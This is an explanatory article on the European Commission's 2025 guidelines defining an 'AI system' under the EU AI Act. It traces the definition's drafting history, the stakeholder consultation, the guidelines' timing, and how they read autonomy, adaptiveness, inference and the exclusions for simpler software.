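# The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an "AI system" under the AI Act

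## Where the definition came from, and why the guidelines were called late

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets common rules for developing, selling and using AI across the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages over several years. On 6 February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how to interpret the Act's definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The Act's rules on AI systems apply only to software that meets this definition.

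What a company must do under the Act depends on the risk that its system poses. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems, meaning AI in uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, are allowed, but the Act requires technical documentation, controls on data quality and human oversight. Article 50 adds transparency duties for a few other types of system. In the final version of its guidelines, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission adds that the vast majority of systems will face no requirements, even if they count as AI. That slightly overstates the case, because the Act originally obliged everyone who provides or deploys an AI system to ensure that their staff understand AI, whatever the risk. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty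 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act, and the guidelines don't cover them.

None of these duties apply to software outside the definition in Article 3(1), whatever people use it for. A bank that uses such software to turn down loan applicants owes them nothing under the AI Act, although data protection and consumer law still apply. Regulators consider how much harm a program could do only after deciding that it is AI, so even a dangerous program can fall outside the Act.

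The key requirement in *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The other conditions are mostly loose. The system must run on machines and work with some independence from people. It may or may not keep learning after release. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit, and its outputs, such as predictions or decisions, must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The definition names no technique, whereas the Commission's first draft was largely a list of techniques.

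### From a list of techniques to a general description

The Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021. Its draft of Article 3(1), which a Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), reproduces beside comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, had two parts. An AI system was software that could produce outputs for objectives set by humans, and that its developers had built with at least one technique from Annex I. That annex, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, contained three groups:

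- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from facts and rules encoded by people, as expert systems do;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

A list is useful because a developer can check a product against it. But the third group included statistics and optimisation, which are common in ordinary software. A program that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses statistics, and one that finds the cheapest delivery route uses optimisation. Read literally, the annex classified both programs as AI. The governments of the member states, which legislate through the Council of the European Union alongside the European Parliament, feared that the law would cover traditional software, according to ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which cites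 the news site Euractiv.

Their answer was a compromise text dated 25 November 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022, ST 14954/22). It deleted Annex I and narrowed Article 3(1) to systems that infer how to reach their objectives using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. Ministers adopted this position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The employers' federation BusinessEurope welcomed the new definition as a step towards the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that had drawn up its own definition, and urged the Council to defend it in the coming negotiations.

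The statistical methods survived the deletion of the annex because the Council of the European Union moved them into a recital, one of the numbered passages in a law's preamble that explain its articles. Recital 6a described learning as optimising a model's parameters from data. Its examples of machine learning included Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods, and logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from weighted inputs. Most of the annex's third group was therefore now listed under the heading of the first. Recital 6 did clearly exclude systems that automatically execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". A bank reading this text in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that its logistic regression model was AI and its hand-written checklist was not.

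The final Act removes the techniques from the article. Its wording closely follows the OECD's definition, in keeping with recital 12, which explains Article 3(1) and in which the legislators call for close alignment with international organisations working on AI (*Recital 12* in the European Commission's online text). The recital keeps the two families of technique from the Council's draft and the exclusion of rules made solely by people, but it drops the examples and doesn't mention logistic regression or any other named statistical method.

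The legislators may have dropped logistic regression as an example because a technology-neutral text does not need examples, in which case it is still machine learning. Or they may have reconsidered whether it belonged. The recital does not show which explanation is correct. The Commission used the 2022 draft selectively when it wrote the guidelines. It copied the Council's list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques almost word for word, left out the statistical examples, and mentioned logistic regression only in a passage on what falls outside the definition.

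Earlier drafts of the Act would also have let the Commission shape the definition through binding legal acts. The 2021 proposal allowed it to amend the list of techniques by delegated act, while the Council's version instead allowed it to specify the techniques through implementing acts. The final Act contains neither power. To clarify what counts as AI, the Commission can only write guidelines, as Article 96(1)(f) requires.

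### What the consultation asked for

The Commission's AI Office, the unit that oversees the Act, consulted on those guidelines and on the banned practices from 13 November to 11 December 2024. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies under contract. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (Publications Office of the European Union, 2025, DOI 10.2759/6218665) covers 88 questions, most of them about the bans. Judging by its percentages, there were roughly 380 respondents.

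Industry organisations, providers of AI systems and companies deploying them submitted 47.2% of the responses, civil society organisations 14.1%, academics 10.7% and citizens 5.74%. CEPS considered the sample skewed towards industry and warned that it might not represent the people whom AI systems affect most. This skew is unsurprising in a four-week consultation on a technical definition. The figures therefore show where companies and other specialists found the text unclear, but they do not measure public opinion.

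The AI Office split the definition into seven elements and asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how much each needed clarifying. The phrase on inferring how to generate outputs received a 10 from 142 respondents and a 1 from 32. For autonomy, 205 respondents, more than 61% of those who answered, gave a rating between 8 and 10. Adaptiveness, a system's capacity to change its behaviour while in use, received a 10 from 111 respondents and a 1 from 48. Few people worried about "machine-based", which 125 rated 1. Opinion on the remaining elements was split, with 1 the most common rating for each.

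In their written answers, many respondents said they feared that a loose reading of "inference" would cover software they had never thought of as AI, and they asked the Commission for a list of exclusions. According to CEPS, they proposed excluding tax calculators, spreadsheet macros, database systems, rule-based decision tools, and linear and logistic regression. They argued that the regression models are deterministic, run on fixed parameters and do not learn after deployment.

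This argument would also exclude a large neural network whose developer freezes its parameters before release and sets it to return the same answer to the same input every time. Few people would deny that such a network is AI, and Article 3(1) makes learning after deployment optional. The Federation of European Data and Marketing (FEDMA) leaves a similar gap in its reply, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines on the Application of the Definition* (2024), which contrasts dynamic, learning-based AI with traditional systems running on hard-coded rules. A regression model fits neither description, because a computer derives its weights from data and they then stay fixed.

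Other respondents feared that if simple software fell outside the law, developers could relabel their AI systems as traditional programs. In January 2025 a coalition of civil society groups, including Amnesty International, Access Now and Privacy International, sent the Commission an open letter. Its first demand was that the guidelines confirm that comparatively "simple" systems fall within the definition. The letter appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, and EDRi's *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights* gives the number of organisations and experts behind it as 27. The coalition argued that a company could otherwise rebuild an AI system as a set of rules and avoid its obligations, even though the system kept the same function and dangers. Their example was SyRI, which the Dutch state used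 to look for possible welfare fraud. They wrote that SyRI seemed simple and explainable, yet did devastating harm, above all to racialised people and people with a migrant background.

SyRI is a good argument for regulating software by the harm it does, but the legislators had already chosen a definition based on how software works. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so the guidelines could not cover purely rule-based programs, as the coalition wanted. The coalition had a stronger case for including simple statistical models. Recital 12 contrasts AI with "simpler traditional software systems", but it sets no minimum complexity for a model that learns from data.

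The coalition also objected to how the AI Office ran the consultation, with little notice, strict character limits and no draft to comment on. Question 2 asked only for examples of software that should fall outside the definition, so in the coalition's view the answers could only narrow the law's scope. The wording that CEPS reproduces supports this. However, Question 1 included an open field where respondents could argue for a broad reading, and some raised the risk of loopholes there.

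CEPS's recommendations offered something to each camp. It suggested a threshold of complexity below which a model would not count as AI and a list of examples of non-AI systems, but also advised considering a system's potential effects on society as well as its technical features. Outsiders could read this analysis only after the guidelines were out. IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, announced its publication on 14 May 2025. By then the Commission had given industry part of what it wanted by excluding several categories of software, and had declined to draw up an exhaustive list.

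### Four days after the deadline

The definition began to apply on Sunday 2 February 2025, together with the bans in Article 5 and the duty on AI literacy. The Commission published the guidelines four days later, on Thursday 6 February. That day, Agence Europe's news report *European Commission publishes its 'guidelines' for defining 'artificial intelligence systems'* described them as "eagerly awaited" since the introduction of the Act.

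The charge of lateness rests mainly on the Commission's own announcement. In *Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition* (2024), the European Commission wrote that the guidelines would help authorities and companies comply ahead of 2 February. It also gave the publication date as "early 2025", and only publication in January could have satisfied both statements. In the consultation paper, the Commission again gave early 2025 for adoption but did not promise that this would come before 2 February. The passage is quoted in *Guidelines on the application of the definition of an AI system* (2024), a reply from ACM, a society of computer scientists. The Commission met its early 2025 target but missed the 2 February one by four days.

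The guidelines missed no legal deadline. *Article 96* in the European Commission's online text requires guidelines on the definition but sets no date for them. In 2026, legislators added a requirement for another set of guidelines to the same article, with a deadline of 1 August 2027.

The delay also exposed no one to a fine. Under *Article 113* of the Act, the chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025, six months after the definition did. Even then, sanctions in practice had to wait until member states designated enforcement authorities, as Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The duties on high-risk systems, where the question of what counts as AI matters most, were originally due on 2 August 2026, almost eighteen months after the guidelines appeared. Legislators have since moved the date for credit scoring and other stand-alone uses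 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

These replies answer the complaint that the guidelines came four days late, but they are weaker against the broader complaint that companies had too little time to prepare. A ban is binding from the day it applies, whether or not breaking it carries a fine, and the literacy duty applied to every company with an AI system. To find out whether it had one, a company had to review and classify its software, which takes more than a couple of days. The Commission opened its consultation three and a half months after the Act entered into force and closed it 53 days before 2 February. Even if the Commission had kept its word by publishing the guidelines in the last week of January, companies would have had almost no time to use them.

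In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council later said that the Act's compliance burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were delayed and national authorities and conformity assessment were set up late. They did not list the guidelines on the definition among the causes.

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February as C(2025) 924, formally a draft whose content it had approved. The final version followed on 29 July 2025 as C(2025) 5053, four days before the penalties chapter took effect. The two versions match apart from the cover page, with all 64 numbered paragraphs the same, including misspellings such as "anomality detection". Companies that had planned around the February text could therefore keep their plans, but the Commission had not corrected any problems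 that people pointed out in the spring.

### Guidance that binds nobody

In both versions, the European Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. National regulators and courts may depart from them. A company that follows them in classifying its software as not AI has a respectable argument if challenged, but no immunity. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and wants each system judged on its own characteristics, which limits how far the examples in the text can settle a real case. The law firm Reed Smith, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, found the guidelines helpful but short of the practical "grip" that organisations need to assess their own position with legal certainty.

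The guidelines are easy to change because they have little legal force. In the notice that accompanied the February text, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the European Commission described them as designed to evolve and promised to update them as necessary, in light of practical experience and new use cases. Under Article 96(2), it can do so on its own initiative or at the request of the member states or the AI Office. It needs no new legislation as long as it stays within the wording of Article 3(1), which only the legislators can change.

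## How the guidelines read autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

The legislators left the wording of Article 3(1) alone when they amended the Act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows. The guidelines therefore still explain the sentence they were written for. In them, the European Commission divides that sentence into seven elements:

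1. The system is machine-based.
2. It works with some level of autonomy.
3. It may show adaptiveness after deployment.
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Its outputs are predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or something similar.
7. Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

A system does not need to show all of these elements at once. The Commission splits a system's life into a building phase, before deployment, and a use phase, after it, citing the explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published on its own definition. Under paragraph 10, an element may appear in one phase and be absent from the other. A regulator therefore has to look at how developers built a system as well as what it does in use. The rule has a gap, however, because the Commission does not assign each element to a phase.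 It discusses the question in detail only for inference.

### Four elements that exclude very little

"Machine-based" covers hardware and software. The European Commission extends it to quantum computers and to biological or organic systems that provide computational capacity. All software runs on a machine, so this element can't distinguish AI from other programs.

A system's objectives are the goals of the task it performs. A developer can encode them explicitly, for instance as a cost function to minimise. They can also be implicit, in which case an observer has to deduce them from the system's behaviour. The Commission distinguishes objectives from a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department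 with its work. Lawyers at Covington call this distinction "not wholly clear" on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy. The distinction matters because the intended purpose helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk.

An output can be a prediction, which estimates an unknown value; content, which is new material such as text or images; or a recommendation, which suggests an action. A recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically. A ranking of job applicants, for example, is a recommendation as long as a recruiter makes the choice. The European Commission accepts that ordinary software also produces predictions and recommendations. It adds that AI can "generally" produce more nuanced outputs, but a general tendency doesn't help to classify a particular program.

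The Commission explains the last element, influence on an environment, by saying that AI systems "are not passive". Environments include data flows and other software, so passing a number from one program to another appears to satisfy this element. The law firm Linklaters wrote in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that it could not see what the element requires beyond producing an output.

### Autonomy

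Every AI system must have autonomy, but a little is enough. Under recital 12, a system needs "some degree" of independence from human involvement. The European Commission changes this to "some reasonable degree" in paragraph 20 but does not say how much is reasonable. The requirement most clearly excludes systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement, and Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) reads the text the same way.

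The Commission adds that human involvement can be indirect, through automated controls with which people delegate or supervise a task. Supervision must amount to full manual control before it takes a system outside the definition. Excluding every supervised system would conflict with the Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and with the Commission's own examples of autonomy, which include an expert system to which people have delegated a process.

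Under paragraph 18 of the guidelines, a system can qualify as autonomous even if a person must enter its inputs, because the test is whether it generates the output by itself. Bellon, Capel and colleagues (2025) give ChatGPT as an example in *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper for a confederation of European data protection officers. The user writes every prompt, and ChatGPT generates a reply that nobody has specified.

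Systems that act much more independently also meet this condition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as e-mail and databases. Some agents ask a person to confirm every action and others complete long sequences of actions alone, and the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both. A system's degree of autonomy becomes important after classification, when its provider designs human oversight and other safeguards.

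This bar is so low that ordinary software meets it. Linklaters points out that most programs run automatically once written, and that its lawyers used Word for their article without continuing help from Microsoft. Word is a weak example, since the person typing determines the text. A payroll program that calculates thousands of payslips overnight is a better one. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, agrees that conventional software satisfies the Act's concept of autonomy, which in its analysis resembles automation.

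Poretschkin also finds a narrower reading that would answer the objection. In paragraph 18, the Commission writes that the output must not be "manually controlled, or explicitly and exactly specified by a human". One could argue that people who write all of a program's rules specify its outputs in advance, so the payroll program would lack autonomy. This reading would bring the legal term closer to its meaning in classical AI research, where an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perception and learning instead of its designer's knowledge. It would also fit the Commission's remark that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand".

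The rest of the guidelines make this narrower reading hard to defend, and a company would be unwise to rely on it. In paragraph 19, the European Commission says that autonomy relates to a system's ability to interact with its surroundings, not to the choice of technique. In paragraph 18 itself, it treats an expert system as autonomous, although human experts supply its rules. The narrower reading would also make the autonomy requirement largely redundant, because it would exclude programs that already fail the inference test.

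### Adaptiveness

A spam filter that retrains itself whenever a user moves a message out of the junk folder is adaptive, and it may later classify the same message differently. Since Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" adapt, the European Commission concludes in paragraph 23 that adaptiveness is optional and does not determine whether a system is AI.

The life-cycle rule completes the answer to the respondents who wanted models with fixed parameters excluded. If a developer trains a model in January, freezes it and releases it in March, the learning in January belongs to the building phase and can still supply the inference that the definition requires. Bellon and colleagues likewise conclude that a trained system which stops adapting at deployment can still be AI. The Act's definition of training data supports this reading, since it refers to fitting an AI system's learnable parameters,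 which developers usually do before release. A frozen model may still fall outside the definition, but a company needs a reason other than the freezing to claim that it does.

It is less clear whether adaptiveness still counts as evidence that a system is AI. Bellon and colleagues call it an indicator, whereas Linklaters notes that the guidelines do not address the point. The Commission does cite a limited capacity to adjust outputs as a reason for excluding some simple systems, which is hard to reconcile with calling adaptiveness optional.

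Newer systems also raise the question of what counts as adapting. Nannini and colleagues include an agent's accumulated memory and its in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from material in the prompt. Neither has to change the underlying model's parameters, so it is debatable whether they amount to the "self-learning capabilities" in recital 12. Classifying an agent doesn't require settling this, because an agent that doesn't adapt is still an AI system if it meets the other conditions.

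### What "infers how" means

The European Commission calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition" that distinguishes AI from other systems. Unfortunately, "inference" means different things to different professions. Poretschkin separates these senses:

- In everyday language, it means drawing a conclusion from known or assumed facts.
- In statistics, it means drawing conclusions about a whole population from a sample.
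- In machine learning, it means applying a model that has already finished training to a new case.
- In the AI Act, it means both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data, as recital 12 explains.

The Commission says the legal meaning of inference is compatible with the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. Under the standard, a premise in AI can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data, so the definition is broad enough to include almost any technique.

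"Inference" has a broader meaning under the AI Act than in machine learning. In supervised learning, as Poretschkin describes it, an algorithm receives a dataset *D* of inputs *x* paired with observed outputs *y*. It searches for a function *h* that turns inputs into outputs and also works on cases outside *D*. It compares candidate functions using a loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the observed outputs. Engineers call the search for *h* "training" and the calculation of *h*(*x*) for a new case "inference". Under the AI Act, deriving *h* from *D* is also inference.

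The word "how" in Article 3(1) is the main reason for treating training as part of inference. All useful software, even the program in a pocket calculator, derives outputs from inputs, so a definition based on that alone would cover nearly every program. The Act requires a system to infer *how* to generate its outputs, which suggests that it must work out the method as well as apply it. A system usually acquires its method while developers are building it. In paragraph 29, the European Commission therefore reads this wording as referring to the building phase and rejects a definition of inference limited to deriving outputs from given inputs.

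Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues emphasised the same word in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), before the guidelines appeared. They argued that a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, is not AI however complex it is, because it does not infer how to decide its outputs. Software that rules on asylum claims is AI if it learned from data how to decide them, but not if it directly applies rules that people wrote, even though the consequences for an applicant may be just as serious.

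The wording of Article 3(1) does not fit the Commission's reading perfectly. A system must infer how to generate outputs "from the input it receives", which sounds like a description of a system in use. The Act also defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces an output, and it defines training data separately. The OECD, whose definition the EU followed closely, offers support for both readings in a blog post. It explains that input includes the data, knowledge and rules that go into a system during development, but it gives inferring how to generate outputs as an example of what a system does in operation.

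The Commission's best evidence is recital 12, which refers to deriving models or algorithms "from inputs or data". The legislators evidently did not confine inputs to the use phase. The Commission says that models are derived primarily in the building phase and outputs are produced predominantly in the use phase, so its division is not absolute. In practice, someone classifying a program needs to find out where its method came from.

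### Machine learning and encoded knowledge

Recital 12 names two families of technique that allow a system to infer. The larger is machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to achieve an objective. The European Commission describes several varieties, which differ in what the system learns from:

- **Supervised learning** uses examples that people have paired with the correct answer. The Commission mentions fraud detection based on labelled transactions and diagnostic devices based on medical images that experts have labelled.
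- **Unsupervised learning** looks for structure in data without labels. Pharmaceutical companies use it to group chemical compounds and predict possible treatments from their similarity to existing drugs.
- **Self-supervised learning**, which the Commission treats as a kind of unsupervised learning, creates its own answers from the data. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and an image system by predicting missing pixels.
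- **Reinforcement learning** works by trial and error, with a reward for good results. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects in this way.

The Commission also lists deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The term describes a model's structure, so it overlaps with the varieties above. Deep networks can learn useful features directly from raw data, whereas with simpler methods people often have to select or construct them.

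The other family consists of logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply knowledge from a range of doctors to a patient's symptoms, and older language software built on grammar and logical meaning. These systems can qualify as AI systems without learning from data because, under recital 12, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the word "or" makes any one of the three enough, which would mean that an expert system qualifies because it reasons.

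It is harder to say how a system infers its own method when people have supplied the rules. Hermanns and colleagues thought that a purely logical system would count if it first worked out a way of deciding cases and then applied it. They doubted that such systems could exist, and the logicians they informally asked did not support the idea either, but they allowed that expert systems with extensive knowledge bases might be an exception. They also noted that one could describe every program as inferring from a symbolic representation of its task. Linklaters similarly notes that all computer programs use logic. Poretschkin avoids the problem by limiting the study to systems that learn from data.

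A medical example shows why the boundary is difficult to draw. An expert system might have one rule linking fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another linking suspected meningitis to a lumbar puncture. It can combine the two rules to recommend the procedure. A programmer could instead write a single fixed instruction linking the symptoms directly to the procedure, and each patient would get the same recommendation from either program. Yet the expert system uses a technique that the Commission lists as AI, while the fixed instruction looks like a rule "defined solely by natural persons", which recital 12 excludes.

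The European Commission does not explain how much reasoning separates a rule-based system that counts as AI from one that does not. In its passage on outputs, it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without saying how they differ from the diagnostic systems it gives as examples of AI. A developer of rule-based medical software could find support in the guidelines for either classification.

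### Two spam filters

The boundary is clearer for machine learning. The European Commission uses an e-mail spam filter as its main example of supervised learning. The filter's developers collect messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the system learns patterns from them. In a simple version, training gives each word a weight for how strongly it is associated with spam. The filter then adds up the weights of the words in each new message and moves the message to the junk folder if the total is high enough.

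An office administrator could instead write a filter by hand that moves any message containing one of forty blocked words to the junk folder. The two filters compare as follows.

| Element | Trained filter | Blocked-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on a computer | Runs on a computer |
| Autonomy | Sorts messages without a person checking each one | Does the same |
| Adaptiveness | Optional, and absent if the weights are fixed | Optional, and absent |
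| Objectives | Separate spam from other mail | Separate spam from other mail |
| Inference | Derives its weights from labelled messages | Derives nothing, because a person chose the words |
| Outputs | Decides where each message goes | Decides where each message goes |
| Environment | Changes what appears in the inbox | Changes what appears in the inbox |

Only inference distinguishes the two filters. Both turn a message into a decision, so both would be AI systems if producing an output from an input were enough. On the narrower reading of autonomy, the blocked-word filter would also fail that element, again because a person wrote its rules.

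The administrator's blocked-word filter follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, and the Commission classes such software as basic data processing. The filter's one possible connection with AI is that it matches words against a list, and the guidelines include "matching" among the operations that logic- and knowledge-based systems use. But recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined.

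The classification could change without any change to the program. Suppose a developer trains a filter, takes the forty words with the highest weights and pastes them into the administrator's program. If the program already used those forty words, it will treat every message as before. However, its rules no longer come solely from people, and the life-cycle rule makes the training relevant, so the new version is probably an AI system on the Commission's reading. A regulator could not discover this by testing the program and would need records of how the developer chose the words.

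## Software the guidelines place outside the definition

An administrator's blocked-word filter falls outside the AI Act because people wrote all its rules. In paragraph 41 of the guidelines, the European Commission adds that some systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" may also fall outside, because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

This second ground has a weaker basis in law. Article 3(1) requires a system to infer and has no separate category for systems that infer only a little. The Commission can point to recital 12, which says the definition should use key characteristics, such as inference, to distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems". But the recital doesn't clearly exempt software that has the characteristic, and a recital can't override an article.

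The meaning of "adjusting output" is also unclear. *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, from the law firm Freshfields, treats it as a positive requirement, so that deterministic methods must be able to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. If that meant learning after release, most image classifiers would fail, even though the Commission makes such learning optional. A more sensible reading is that the output must respond to patterns in the input. An image classifier would meet that requirement because its answer depends on the photograph, but a program that always predicts the average would not.

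The Commission then describes four categories of excluded software.

| Category | Examples | Main reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | Learned approximations in weather models, allocation of satellite bandwidth | The system only makes an established computation more efficient |
| Basic data processing | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, survey statistics | The system follows fixed instructions or only describes data |
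| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses minimax search | The system applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, average demand in a shop | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

The Commission applies no single test for exclusion. It excludes heuristics based on their technique, dashboards and optimisation tools based on their purpose, and simple predictions based on their performance. It also treats many years of settled use as a sign that a system falls outside the definition.

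### Fixed instructions and descriptions of data

The exclusion of basic data processing has the firmest support in the Act, because the Commission takes the test for it from recital 12. The test, set out in paragraph 46 of the guidelines, is whether the software works without learning, reasoning or modelling. When a shop searches its database for every customer who bought a certain product last month, a person has chosen the criterion and the database only applies it. The same is true of software that calculates an average from a survey.

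Poretschkin reaches this result by ranking systems from level 0 to level 4, according to how strongly data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs. Hard-coded rules, counts and averages are at level 0, because a person specified the whole calculation in advance. Deep neural networks are at level 4, because they even learn how to represent their inputs.

In paragraph 47, the Commission also excludes software intended solely for descriptive analysis, hypothesis testing or visualisation. Examples include a dashboard that shows total sales, average sales per region and trends over time, and a program that checks opinion polls for reliability, correlation and statistical significance. According to the Commission, such systems "simply present data in an informative way".

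A trend is harder to exclude than a total or an average. If a dashboard fits a straight line to monthly sales, it estimates the slope from the data. That puts it at level 1 on Poretschkin's scale, and most statisticians would call it modelling. The exclusion then has to rest on the dashboard's purpose, which is to describe past sales and leave the conclusions to a manager. Article 3(1) gives this some support, because it refers to outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and a chart of last year's sales doesn't fit comfortably under any of them. But "such as" leaves the list open, and a regulator could call a chart "content".

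In paragraph 48, the Commission excludes a minimax chess program because it can assess positions without first learning from data. The program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It usually can't search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions it reaches with a formula, for instance by counting a queen as nine pawns. It then chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always replies as strongly as possible.

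Recital 12 supports only part of this reasoning. Under the recital, the fact that people wrote all the program's rules counts in favour of excluding it. But the recital also recognises logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which don't learn from data either, so the absence of learning alone doesn't justify exclusion.

### Making an established method faster

In paragraph 43, the Commission excludes physics-based weather models that use machine learning to approximate part of the calculation. These models calculate how the atmosphere changes by solving equations from physics. Some processes, such as turbulence and the behaviour of droplets inside clouds, take a lot of computing power to calculate. Developers can train a machine learning model to approximate these processes and feed the results back into the physics model, which still produces the forecast. In paragraph 44, the Commission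 also excludes a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and to allocate power and bandwidth.

The Commission says it excludes these optimisation systems because they have the capacity to infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". As the civil liberties group ICCL points out, this contradicts recital 12, under which the capacity to infer itself transcends basic data processing. It also conflicts with paragraph 46, where the Commission describes basic data processing as working without machine learning, since both of its examples of optimisation use machine learning.

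The Commission gives a better reason in paragraph 45. These systems may adjust themselves automatically, but they do so to improve computational performance, not to change their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) system definition* (2025) similarly places tools that only improve computational performance outside the definition unless they involve intelligent decision-making. On this view, whether a system is excluded depends on the purpose of its learned model.

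Linklaters objects that the weather exclusion seems to depend on a subjective assessment of purpose instead of an objective assessment of the technology. The objection is good because purpose normally matters only once software counts as an AI system and someone has to decide whether it is high-risk.

The word "optimisation" doesn't limit the category much. Poretschkin notes that training any machine learning model involves minimising a loss function, which is mathematical optimisation. Read broadly, the exclusion could therefore cover much of machine learning. Recital 4 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists "optimising operations and resource allocation" among the benefits of AI, and the satellite system allocates resources.

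A 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a recital about AI systems intended solely for "performance optimisation". Under the recital, these systems do not fulfil a safety function, which matters for deciding whether they are high-risk. The legislators evidently thought that some optimisation tools were AI systems. This is also evidence against the Commission's position, but only modest evidence, because "performance optimisation" could mean tuning an engine or a factory line rather than speeding up a computation.

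An exclusion limited to models that approximate an established calculation would be easier to defend. In the weather example, the equations already determine what the learned model should produce, and developers can check its answers against the slower calculation. A neural network that forecast the weather directly from past observations would have no such calculation to approximate. Excluding the satellite system would be harder to defend on this basis, because no established formula determines future user demand. Even the narrower exclusion would be hard to reconcile with recital 12, since the approximation is still a model derived from data.

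The Commission also treats long use as an indication that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. ICCL considers the length of use irrelevant, and Linklaters says it is hardly a principled basis for drawing the line. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog Data Protection Report, offers one possible explanation, which is that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. The drafting history supports this a little, because the Council of the European Union narrowed the definition in 2022 to separate AI from "more classical software systems", but it did so by naming techniques, without considering their age.

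The Commission's examples also count against using age as a test. It classes "early generation" medical expert systems as AI, although they are decades old. Conversely, in the weather example, the physics model has the long record, and the learned approximation is newer.

### Predicting the average

Under paragraph 49, a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical learning rule can match its performance, even if the system technically relies on machine learning. The systems given as examples all use a past average as their prediction. One forecasts a share price from its historical mean, and another forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A customer support system estimates how long a request will take from the mean time taken to resolve past requests. Analysts use such predictions as a baseline for judging whether a more advanced model adds anything.

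The Commission is right that these programs can count as machine learning. Suppose a shop sold *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ items on the past *n* days and wants to predict every day's sales with a single number *b*. A standard way to fit *b* is to minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(*y*ᵢ − *b*)². Setting the derivative, −2Σ(*y*ᵢ − *b*), to zero gives *b* = Σ*y*ᵢ/*n*, the average. The average is therefore the result of a learning procedure that fits only one number. One can equally say that a person chose the formula for an average and the computer applied it, which is why Poretschkin puts averages at level 0. On that description, the exclusion follows from recital 12 without any test of performance.

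The performance test has no basis in Article 3(1) or recital 12, and it produces strange results. If a company trained a large neural network to forecast share prices and it did no better than the historical mean, paragraph 49, read literally, would place the network outside the Act because it works badly. A neural network that screened job applicants badly could be excluded for the same reason, even though it could still keep people from getting jobs.

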